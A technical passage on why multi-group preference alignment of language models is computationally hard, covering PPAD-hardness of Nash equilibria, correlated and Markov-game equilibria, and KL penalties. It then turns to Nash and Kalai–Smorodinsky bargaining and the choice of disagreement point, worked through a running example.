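The policies that $f$ leaves unchanged for every player are exactly the equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues divide the space of policies into tiny cells and label each corner with the response whose probability $f$ lowers most. If a cell's corners have all of one player's labels, $f$ barely moves any point in the cell, so the cell contains an approximate equilibrium. A fixed rule leads from each cell to at most one next cell, which makes the search for such a cell an End of the Line problem.

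The harder half of the proof goes in the other direction, turning a PPAD-complete fixed-point problem into a game. Daskalakis and colleagues use many players with two strategies each, and each player's probability of choosing one of the two represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players act as components that add, multiply or compare these numbers at equilibrium. The comparisons are unreliable when two numbers are equal, so the construction evaluates the problem's function at many nearby points and averages the results. The last step replaces all these players with three.

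Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players. Many researchers had expected two-player games to be easier, partly because a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational numbers, while some three-player games with rational payoffs have only irrational ones.

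These hardness results are conditional, since nobody has proved that PPAD problems need more than polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by two complexity theorists on the blog Computational Complexity.

### How much accuracy costs

Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so approximate ones matter more. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. If each player has $N$ strategies, the difficulty of finding such an equilibrium depends on whether $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows.

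The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of any two-player game by moving from corner to corner of a geometric figure, much as the simplex method does for linear programs. Daskalakis and colleagues say it appears efficient in practice, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

**Errors that shrink with the game.** Chen, Deng and Teng prove that the problem remains PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ is $1/N^c$, for any fixed $c > 0$. So no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$ unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Slightly perturbing the payoffs at random doesn't help either, assuming PPAD problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. In linear programming, by contrast, small random perturbations make the simplex method fast.

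When the allowed error $\varepsilon$ is fixed, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$. Suppose we draw about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ strategies at random from each player's equilibrium policy and play them in equal proportions. With positive probability, every strategy's payoff against the sample is within about $\varepsilon$ of its payoff against the original policy, so the sample is also an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm can therefore find one by trying all samples of this size. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. For $N = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ is already near 700, so the algorithm matters for theory rather than practice.

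*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that this running time is nearly unavoidable for some constant error $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes "ETH for PPAD", an exponential time hypothesis which states that End of the Line with circuits of total size $n$ takes time $2^n$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) reached a similar bound from a stronger conjecture, and its construction shows why the running time has a logarithm in the exponent. It starts from a game with $n$ small players on each side and groups each side's players into blocks of $\sqrt n$. One large player then controls each side, and a strategy names a block and a choice for everyone in it. Each large player therefore has about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ strategies, so time $2^n$ equals $N^{\log N}$.

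Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the original exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns logical formulas, in October 2026. The new algorithm decides whether a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable in time of about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. It also applies to End of the Line, because a formula of proportional size can describe the two circuits. But it lowers the exponent by less than a factor of $\log n$, and ETH for PPAD, which is Rubinstein's assumption, ignores such factors. The algorithm therefore does not refute that assumption, although it refutes the hypothesis most closely related to it.

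In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 to extend the bound to shrinking errors. As long as $\varepsilon$ is well above $1/\sqrt N$, no algorithm can do much better than the exponent $\log N/\varepsilon^2$. This result assumes ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, that satisfying even most of the gates in a certain type of circuit is PPAD-hard. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has since released a proof of the second conjecture.

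Polynomial-time algorithms exist for very large errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites one that achieves $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and a newer one that improves on it. With an error of 1/3 in a preference game, a player could raise its win rate from 50% to 83% by deviating, so such a solution is of little use.

### Two groups are enough

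These theorems concern games with arbitrary payoffs. A preference game has more structure, since both players choose from the same responses and each oracle's probabilities for a pair must add up to 1. Its equilibria are still hard to compute, because a preference game with two groups can encode any two-player game.

Take a game in which player 1 picks one of $n$ rows, player 2 picks one of $m$ columns, and the payoffs $R(i,j)$ and $C(i,j)$ lie between 0 and 1. Create a response $r_i$ for each row and a response $c_j$ for each column. Then define the two groups' oracles by

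$$P_1(r_i \succ c_j) = 0.9 + 0.1\,R(i,j), \qquad P_2(c_j \succ r_i) = 0.9 + 0.1\,C(i,j).$$

Reverse comparisons take the complement, so $P_1(c_j \succ r_i) = 0.1 - 0.1\,R(i,j)$. Two row responses always tie at one half, and so do two column responses. Both players may give any of the $n+m$ responses, and there is no KL penalty. Player 1's win rates are then:

| | Player 2 gives a row response | Player 2 gives a column response |
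|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gives a row response | 0.5 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Player 1 gives a column response | 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 |

Whatever player 2 does, every row response earns player 1 at least 0.4 more than any column response. At equilibrium, player 1 therefore gives only row responses, and by the same argument player 2 gives only column responses. Their payoffs are then $0.9 + 0.1R(i,j)$ and $0.9 + 0.1C(i,j)$. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which deviations are profitable, so the equilibria are exactly those of the original game.

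The argument also works for approximate equilibria. Suppose no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. If player 2 gives row responses with probability $q$, replacing them with column responses would gain at least $0.4q$, so $q$ is at most $2.5\varepsilon$. Now delete the dominated responses from both policies and rescale the rest. Deleting them can only raise player 1's payoff, so no row response beats player 1's new policy by more than $\varepsilon$ in the preference game. A gain of $\Delta$ in the original game shows up there as $0.1(1-q)\Delta$, which gives

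$$\Delta \le \frac{10\,\varepsilon}{1-2.5\,\varepsilon}.$$

The same bound holds for player 2. An efficient method for two-group preference games would therefore solve every two-player game with an error about ten times as large. This means that computing equilibria of preference games is also PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial accuracy, and that Rubinstein's bound applies to them with a constant about a tenth of the original. Because preference games are themselves two-player games, the problem is also in PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete.

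Alice and Bob's choice of restaurant is an example of this embedding. Their payoffs, once halved, lie between 0 and 1. Group 1 then prefers Alice's response to Bob's with probability 1 when both answer "Italian", 0.95 when both answer "Thai", and 0.9 when their answers differ. Group 2 prefers Bob's response to Alice's with probabilities 0.95, 1 and 0.9 in the same three cases. This preference game has the same three equilibria as the original.

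The problem is hard even without a preference cycle, since group 1 ranks all the row responses equally, above all the column responses, and group 2 has the opposite ranking. It is also hard when every person votes by a fixed ranking. Let $w_{ij} = (1-R(i,j))/(2nm)$, and suppose a share $w_{ij}$ of group 1 ranks the other row responses first, then $c_j$, then $r_i$, then the other column responses. An equal share ranks $r_i$ first and $c_j$ last, with every row response above every column response, which restores the ties. Everyone else in the group also ranks every row response above every column response. Any order not specified is random. Then $r_i$ beats $c_j$ with probability $1 - w_{ij}$, which increases linearly with $R(i,j)$. If group 2 is built the same way with rows and columns swapped, the embedding works. The relevant differences in win rate are now much smaller, so this version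 proves hardness only at inverse-polynomial accuracy.

It does require the strength of a preference to depend on the particular pair. A Bradley–Terry oracle excludes this. If all the row responses tie with each other, they have the same reward, and the same holds for the column responses. $P_1(r_i \succ c_j)$ must then be the same for every $i$ and $j$, which leaves only games where $R$ is constant. Games between Bradley–Terry groups are easy to solve, because each player has a dominant strategy.

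Equilibria are also easy to find when every group's preferences meet the following condition: if the group weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it prefers $x$ to $z at least as strongly as it prefers $x$ to $y$ or $y$ to $z$. A group's top-ranked response then does at least as well as any other against every opponent, so finding an equilibrium only requires finding each group's favourite. Whether a multi-group preference game is hard therefore depends on how far real groups depart from this condition. Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each group assumes that the condition holds, which removes the difficulty.

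### Letting the players coordinate

One escape is to ask for less than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of responses from a joint distribution $\mu$ and privately tells each player its own part. No player can gain by giving a different response from the one recommended. For player 1, with payoff $u_1$, this means

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y,y')\,\big[u_1(z,y') - u_1(y,y')\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } z,$$

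and player 2 has matching constraints. These are linear in the unknowns $\mu(y,y')$, so a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy the further condition $\mu(y,y') = \pi_1(y)\,\pi_2(y')$. Products of unknowns are not linear, and this is where the linear program fails.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is even weaker than a correlated equilibrium, because each player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. No-regret self-play approaches this weaker kind. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that people often say such self-play reaches a correlated equilibrium, though it isn't guaranteed to. Alice and Bob reach a correlated equilibrium if a fair coin picks the restaurant for both of them.

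Coordination solves the computational problem but does little for groups in conflict. In the running example with Bradley–Terry votes, each player has a strictly dominant answer, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 plays A and player 2 plays C. A mediator can help players who want to coordinate, but these two would play their dominant answers whatever it advised.

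### Conversations with several turns

Even coarse correlated equilibria can be hard to compute when early answers affect later ones, as they do in a conversation. The standard model is a Markov game, in which the players' choices at each step determine their rewards and the next state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on games with no fixed end, where future rewards count for less. Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is hard if the policies must be stationary, meaning they depend on the current state but not on the time. This is true even with two players when only one of them controls how the state changes. Efficient algorithms exist if the policies may also depend on the time.

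When players each run their own learning algorithm in a one-shot game, standard algorithms give every player vanishing regret. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in Markov games, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The result holds for two players whose policies depend only on the current state and time step, and for three players with arbitrary policies. It applies even if a central designer knows the whole game and computes the sequence of policies for everyone.

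The reason is that a no-regret sequence of independent policies would form a coarse correlated equilibrium made of only a few such policies. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game from a one-shot game and show that any equilibrium of this form yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Without a shared random signal to coordinate them, the players therefore still face the hard problem of finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players must learn the game by playing it, the number of episodes they need grows exponentially with the number of players, and this bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

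Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues also give a positive result for conversations of limited length. They consider a mediator who gives each player their entire policy in advance. The usual method of solving the game backwards from the last step can then fail. Suppose Alice can either take a payoff of 1.25 or go out with Bob to a restaurant chosen by coin flip. Going out is worth 1.5 on average, so a mediator using the backward method tells her to go. But if her instructions reveal that the restaurant will be Thai, she expects only 1 from going out and takes the 1.25.

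They address this by using, at each step, a correlated equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation. For $K$ players (the groups), $S$ states, $H$ steps and at most $A$ actions, the running time is about $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(K)}$. This is polynomial when the number of players is fixed, but it grows exponentially as players are added. They also prove that the problem is PPAD-hard when recommendations must be independent across states, both for many players and for a few players when the allowed error is exponentially small.

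### A penalty strong enough to force agreement

The KL penalty offers a different way out, since it limits how sharply each player reacts to the other. With two players, player 1's best reply to $\pi_2$ is

$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P_1(y \succ \pi_2)/\tau}.$$

Suppose player 2 moves a share $d$ of its probability from some responses to others. The gap between any two responses' win rates against player 2 then changes by at most $2d$, so the gap between their exponents changes by at most $2d/\tau$. The logistic curve's slope is at most ¼, so player 1's reply moves by at most a quarter of that, or $d/(2\tau)$.

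If $\tau$ is above ½, every change in one policy causes a smaller change in the other. The best-reply map is then a contraction, so repeated replies converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point, and the error shrinks by a factor of $2\tau$ in each round. Vojnović proves that the equilibrium is unique above the same threshold. At $\tau = 1$ the error halves every round, so twenty rounds reduce it by a factor of about a million. The argument covers any number of players, since each payoff is an average over opponents.

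The drawback is that the policy learns very little. In the running example with votes by ranking, if $\tau = 1$ and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, player 1 answers A, B and C about 44%, 33% and 23% of the time.

Computing an equilibrium becomes hard again when the penalty is weak. With $N$ responses and a uniform reference policy, the penalty is at most $\tau \ln N$, so an equilibrium of the penalised game is an equilibrium of the unpenalised one to within $\tau \ln N$. An efficient method that worked for penalties as small as $1/N$ would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem. Penalties used in practice fall between the ranges covered by this argument and the contraction argument. For $\tau = 0.1$ and a million responses, $\tau \ln N$ is about 1.4, which is more than the range of a win rate, so the bound does not imply hardness. But 0.1 is also well below ½, so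 the contraction argument provides no guarantee.

### Choosing a good equilibrium and withstanding coalitions

A developer who can find some equilibrium may still want a better one. In the restaurant game, for example, both players prefer either of the other equilibria to the mixed one. Daskalakis and colleagues note that finding an equilibrium typically becomes NP-complete when it must have a special property, such as the highest total utility. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), even deciding whether some equilibrium of a two-player game gives a chosen strategy positive probability is NP-hard. The embedding preserves the equilibria and the ranking of their total payoffs, so these results also apply to two-group preference games.

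Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, show that finding even an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time if its total payoff must be nearly the best possible. Their proof assumes the original exponential time hypothesis, so it no longer holds as stated, though a slightly weaker assumption may repair it. A developer can easily choose a correlated equilibrium with the best total payoff by making total payoff the objective of the linear program.

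Groups might also act together, but a Nash equilibrium only guards against deviations by one player. A strong equilibrium also guards against joint deviations, but some games have none. One example is the prisoner's dilemma that arises when each player receives its group's expected utility. Whatever policies the players choose in that game, either one player alone or both together can gain by switching.

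*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a proof that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even in symmetric two-player games. The paper proposes a substitute that always exists, which is the joint plan that minimises the largest average gain any coalition could get by deviating. In the running example, this plan has player 1 answer B 48% of the time and player 2 answer B 71% of the time, with A and C as their other answers. Some coalition can still gain 0.086 per member, compared with 0.20 if the players always answer A and C and 0.18 if both always answer B.

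With two groups, a small linear program gives this plan. With many groups, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar prove that the smallest possible gain is NP-hard even to approximate, including when only single players may deviate. Their algorithm is fast when few players influence each other's payoffs, but in a preference game where every policy competes with every other, its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. They also prove a matching lower bound, but it assumes a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted along with the original.

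### Teams, and agreement among many agents

Equilibria can be hard to compute even when a game has only two opposed interests. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* for games in which everyone on one team receives the same payoff and everyone on the other team receives its negative, but teammates choose independently. With two players on each side, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even at inverse-polynomial accuracy, so these games are as hard as general-sum games. Whether a constant error also requires quasi-polynomial time is still open.

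Finding an equilibrium is somewhat easier when a team plays against a single opponent. That problem is complete for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD that covers problems solvable by gradual local improvement, though this may take very many steps. The problem is hard because the teammates can't coordinate. If two teammates could choose a joint strategy, they would count as one player and the minimax theorem would apply.

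This explains why a single adversary in the worst-case game chooses both the judging group and the rival response. Two separate adversaries could get stuck at a pair of choices that neither could improve alone, even though changing both would hurt the learner more. The robust method of Ahmed and colleagues has exactly two players on each side. Their game has a different set of strategies, so the new theorem doesn't cover it directly. But the theorem shows why they need a penalty strong enough to make each team's problem convex, apart from the NP-hard inner problem they set out to avoid.

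The amount of communication needed, like computing time, grows with the number of parties. Nayebi (2026), cited by Cai and colleagues, considers agents who exchange messages until they approximately agree, with high probability, on the value of every objective. The lower bound on this communication grows with the number of agents and the number of objectives, and it holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power. As a simple illustration, ten groups that compare notes in pairs on a hundred objectives need 4,500 comparisons. It therefore helps to limit the list of objectives before negotiating over it. But agreement here means sharing an estimate, so two groups can agree about what each of them wants and still want different things.

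### What hardness means for training

NLHF has training methods that provably approach an equilibrium for any preference oracle. With one player per group and arbitrary oracles, PPAD-hardness means that no polynomial-time method can have a comparable guarantee unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. A cleverer analysis alone therefore can't supply the missing convergence proof for the heterogeneous version of MNPO. A proof would need an extra assumption about the groups' preferences, a stronger penalty or a weaker goal.

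Training may still succeed on a given set of groups, because the hardness results describe the worst games of each size, and the games in the proofs encode circuits. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) similarly notes that modern solvers handle many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a hardness proof is a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. Chen, Deng and Teng cite a proof that games with fully random payoffs are easy to solve, although their own result shows that adding a little noise to a hard game is not enough to make it easy.

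Real preferences probably have structure that makes equilibria easier to compute. With two groups, only the difference between their oracles, $P_1 - P_2$, keeps the game from being constant-sum. If the groups differ along only a few dimensions, the table of these differences may have low rank, meaning that all its entries are combinations of a few patterns. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues cite an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$ when the rank is fixed. Nobody seems to have measured this rank for real groups of annotators.

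A polynomial-time algorithm can also be impractical. Even the linear program for the pooled game is too large to solve for a real language model. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is an extreme case of this gap between theory and practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

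Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. With a full table of win rates, a developer can compare each player's payoff with the payoff from its best single response. With a real model, the developer can freeze the other players, train one player further, and measure how much it gains. A large gain proves that the policies were not in equilibrium, but a small gain is weaker evidence that they were, because the extra training may have missed a better policy.

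When two blocs have clear favourites, the equilibrium is easy to compute but isn't a compromise. Bargaining over a single policy aims at mutual gain. It also avoids the difficulty of computing equilibria in harder games, because with known utilities it leads to a convex optimisation problem.

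## Bargaining over a single policy

Suppose the two groups in the running example negotiate over how often the model should answer A, B and C, and a default policy stays in place if they fail to agree. Each group will accept only policies that it likes at least as much as the default. Many policies usually pass this test, and the groups disagree about which is best. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives a rule for choosing one. The rule picks a single joint outcome, so it differs from the Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a strategy.

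### Four conditions and one rule

Under a policy $\pi$, group $g$ has the expected utility

$$U_g(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,u_g(y).$$

A policy's utility profile lists this number for every group. In the running example, the profiles of A, B and C are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the profiles of all possible policies fill the triangle between these points. The set of profiles is always convex, because a mixture of two policies has a profile on the line segment between theirs. Nash got convexity by letting the bargainers agree to a lottery, and a language model's policy is already a lottery over responses.

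The disagreement point $d = (d_1, d_2)$ gives each group's utility if bargaining fails. If developers would then keep the reference policy, $d_g = U_g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one profile for every convex set and disagreement point, and Nash required four things of it:

- Pareto efficiency: no other policy makes both groups better off. This excludes an even split between A and C, since both groups prefer B.
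- Symmetry: if swapping the groups leaves the problem unchanged, they receive equal utility. This expresses the assumption that the two sides bargain equally well.
- Scale invariance: a person's choices between lotteries fix their utilities only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Replacing $u_g$ with $a\,u_g + b$, and adjusting $d_g$ to match, must therefore leave the chosen policy the same.
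- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing policies that the groups would not have chosen does not change their choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists individual rationality as a further axiom, which says that no group ends up below its disagreement utility. Whenever both groups can gain, exactly one rule meets all these conditions. It maximises the product of the gains,

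$$\max_\pi\; \big(U_1(\pi)-d_1\big)\big(U_2(\pi)-d_2\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U_1(\pi)\ge d_1,\;\; U_2(\pi)\ge d_2.$$

The proof is short. Shift the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and rescale them so that the profile with the largest product is (1, 1). Suppose some profile $(p, q)$ had $p + q > 2$. Moving a small share $t$ of the probability towards it would give the product

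$$\big(1+t(p-1)\big)\big(1+t(q-1)\big) = 1 + t\,(p+q-2) + t^2(p-1)(q-1),$$

which is above 1 when $t$ is small enough. But 1 is the largest product, so no such profile exists, and the whole set lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. Now draw a square around the set, with one side on that line and (1, 1) at the middle of that side. The square is symmetric between the groups, so symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as its only possible solution. The original set is a part of the square that contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is therefore its solution too.

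Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine objects. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill also gave up a box, the gains would be 8 and 6, and their product would fall from 60 to 48. Bill's and Jack's gains are on separate, arbitrary scales and can't be meaningfully compared, so the closer numbers in the second trade don't show that it is more equal.

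Narahari describes bargaining as a situation in which nobody can impose an agreement on a player who does not approve it. Users of a language model have no such veto, because the developer decides. The Nash solution therefore serves as a standard for an impartial arbitrator, though it can also arise approximately from negotiation. Garrido-Merchán describes a model in which two players take turns making offers and patience gives a player bargaining power. As both become very patient, the advantage of moving first disappears and the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

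### A concave problem

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rule becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_g \log\big(U_g(\pi) - d_g\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1,\;\; \pi(y)\ge 0.$$

Each $U_g$ is linear in the response probabilities. The logarithm of a positive linear function is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. Every local maximum is therefore a global one, and standard methods can approximate the maximum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Because a single optimiser chooses the policy, the hardness of computing equilibria does not arise, and an extra group only adds a term to the sum.

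If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, both groups start at about 0.57. B raises both to 0.7, and no other policy has a higher product, so B is the solution.

Now suppose the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Group 1 starts at 0.87 and group 2 at 0.17. No single response improves on this for both groups, but some mixtures of A and B do. If the policy answers A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the product of the gains is

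$$(0.3a - 0.17)(0.53 - 0.7a),$$

which is largest at $a \approx 0.66$. The bargain is about 66% A and 34% B, with utilities of about 0.90 and 0.24.

The Nash policy also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each group's weight is one divided by its gain. In the skewed example, the gains are 0.029 and 0.067, so the weights are in the ratio 70 to 30. With those weights, A and B both score 0.7 and C scores 0.3. A developer cannot set the weights in advance, because they depend on the solution. Even with the right weights, ordinary reward maximisation would not find the 66–34 split, because every mix of A and B scores the same.

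The problem is concave in the response probabilities but not in the parameters of a neural network, so training a real model has no such guarantee. Training also cannot start from the reference policy if that is the disagreement point, because every gain is zero there and the logarithm is undefined. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, describe a way around this that Navon and colleagues introduced for training one model on several tasks. The tasks bargain over each small training step, and the disagreement point is no update. If $\tau_i$ is the direction that most improves task $i$, the step is $\sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$, where the positive weights solve

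$$\alpha_i\;\tau_i\cdot\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\tau_j\Big) = 1 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

When the directions are at right angles, each weight is one divided by the length of $\tau_i$, so a task with a steep gradient gets no extra influence. If the tasks were replaced by groups, every sufficiently small step would help every group, and training would stop when no such step existed.

### What the rule needs from comparisons

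Comparisons determine a group's Bradley–Terry rewards $r_g$ only up to an added constant $b_g$, but the constant cancels if the disagreement point comes from a policy:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big(r_g(y)+b_g\big) - \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big(r_g(y)+b_g\big) = \sum_y \big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)\,r_g(y).$$

The scale of the rewards is ambiguous too, because comparisons cannot show whether a group cares strongly or just judges consistently. This doesn't affect the bargain, because multiplying one group's rewards by a positive number multiplies the Nash product of every policy by the same number, so the best policy stays the same. Under the max-min rule or the sum of rewards, rescaling one group's rewards can change which policy is selected.

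A KL penalty inside each group's utility would make the scale of the rewards matter again, because the penalty does not grow with them. A fixed limit on the KL divergence avoids this, because the set of policies within the limit does not depend on anyone's rewards. That set is also convex, so the problem stays concave.

The drawback of scale invariance is that the rule ignores how much one group has at stake compared with another. If all of group 2's utilities were a hundredth as large, so that it hardly cared which answer it got, the bargain would be the same. How much a group values B relative to A and C still affects the bargain, but votes by ranking do not reveal this. If both groups valued B at 0.5 instead of 0.7, then whatever the reference policy, no other policy would be better for both groups, so bargaining would change nothing.

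### Other ways to weigh the groups

The product is one of a family of welfare rules that Zhong and colleagues write as

$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac1K\sum_{g=1}^K v_g^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,$$

where $v_g$ is the value that group $g$ receives. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the utilitarian rule, which maximises the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by their product. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest value and underlies max-min training. Within this family, only the product is unaffected when one group's utilities change scale, and only the average is unaffected when they shift by a constant. Measuring gains from a disagreement point gives the product both properties.

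Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms for two players also leads to a unique solution. Their rule first asks how much each group could gain if the other gained nothing. It then picks the efficient policy that gives both groups the same fraction of that maximum. The table shows what each rule selects in the running example, with the egalitarian rule applied to gains over the reference policy:

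| Reference policy (A, B, C) | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | B | B | B | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | B | 25% A, 75% B | 17% A, 83% B | 15% A, 85% B |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | B | 70% A, 30% B | 66% A, 34% B | 66% A, 34% B |

The utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point. In the last row it lowers group 1 from 0.87 to 0.7, which group 1 would refuse in a real negotiation. The egalitarian rule is the most favorable to the group that starts ahead. Group 1 loses 0.3 and group 2 gains 0.7 for each unit of probability moved from A to B, so equalizing their gains leaves more of the probability on A.

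The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ over independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose disagreement gives both groups nothing, and the model learns a new response D, worth 1 to group 1 and 0.65 to group 2. Whatever utility group 1 receives, group 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from B to D, and group 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.65. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity axiom that forbids such a loss. Under their rule, the model answers D 74% of the time and C 26%, which gives each group 0.74. But compared with always answering D, group 1 loses 0.26 while group 2 gains only 0.09, so the Nash solution does not seem unreasonable.

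The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both favour the less risk-averse side. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, two agents divide a pie. One values a share $x$ at $x$, and the other, who is risk-averse, values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$. The first agent gets two thirds of the pie under the Nash rule and 62% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Symmetry gives both groups equal weight, although group 1 has 60% of the people. A developer can change the weights by raising each group's gain to a different power. With the uniform reference policy, B remains the solution unless one group has more than 70% of the weight. Giving every group equal weight also lets a group gain influence by splitting up. If group 2 counted as three identical groups, it would have 75% of the weight, and the policy would answer C about 3% of the time. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight and describe this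 as a normative choice.

### Where the fallback comes from

In the skewed example, group 2 ends up with 0.24 instead of 0.7 because the reference policy already favours group 1. A reference policy largely reflects its training text, and nobody agreed that it was a fair starting point. Critics can therefore object that bargaining from it carries its bias into the result.

The product rule makes little difference here. Any efficient policy that leaves neither group worse off than the reference answers A between 57% and 76% of the time and B otherwise, so every rule that respects the disagreement point must give a policy in that range. If the reference policy answered A 90% of the time, B 10% and C never, the range would shrink to that policy alone. Bargaining can replace a wasteful mixture of A and C with B, but it does not correct an imbalance between the groups when the reference policy is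 already efficient.

In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) point out a similar difficulty in automated negotiation, where models trained on records of human bargaining reproduce the power imbalances in those records. They steer a generative model towards the Nash solution, and it reaches 54% and 89% of full efficiency on two collections of human negotiations. But their model takes each side's disagreement point as an input, so it does not correct imbalances caused by one side's weak fallback.

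Defenders of the reference policy can reply that it at least sets a minimum for each group's payoff. NLHF can leave group 2 with nothing, while the bargain cannot take it below 0.17. Group 2 also gains more from the bargain than group 1 does (0.067 against 0.029), but this is not evidence of fairness because the groups' scales are not comparable under the bargaining rule.

RLHF also depends on the reference policy, through its KL penalty, but that dependence fades as the penalty weakens. If developers add the two groups' rewards, weakening the penalty moves the policy to B from any reference policy that sometimes answers B. The bargained policy stays near the skewed reference even with no penalty.

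A more convincing reply is to choose a different disagreement point. It need not be the model before training, because the unknown constants cancel for any baseline policy. Narahari lists three candidates: the utility each player can guarantee whatever the other does, the utilities in a natural equilibrium, or a point that follows from the threats each side could rationally make. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) trains one model on several losses by first finding an equilibrium of the competition between them, then using bargaining to improve on it.

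The groups have such an equilibrium when each has its own player and the model picks a player with probability proportional to its group's size. In equilibrium, each player gives its own group's favourite, and the groups get 0.6 and 0.4. Each group can also guarantee itself that much, so two of Narahari's candidates are the same here. Bargaining from this point produces a policy that chooses B almost all the time, which resolves the prisoner's dilemma the separate players faced.

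| Disagreement point | Utilities without agreement | Bargain | Utilities with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response a third of the time | 0.57, 0.57 | Always B | 0.70, 0.70 |
| A group's favourite, drawn by group size | 0.60, 0.40 | 5% A, 95% B | 0.71, 0.67 |
| A refusal that group 1 values at 0.6 and group 2 at 0 | 0.60, 0 | 33% A, 67% B | 0.80, 0.47 |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.87, 0.17 | 66% A, 34% B | 0.90, 0.24 |

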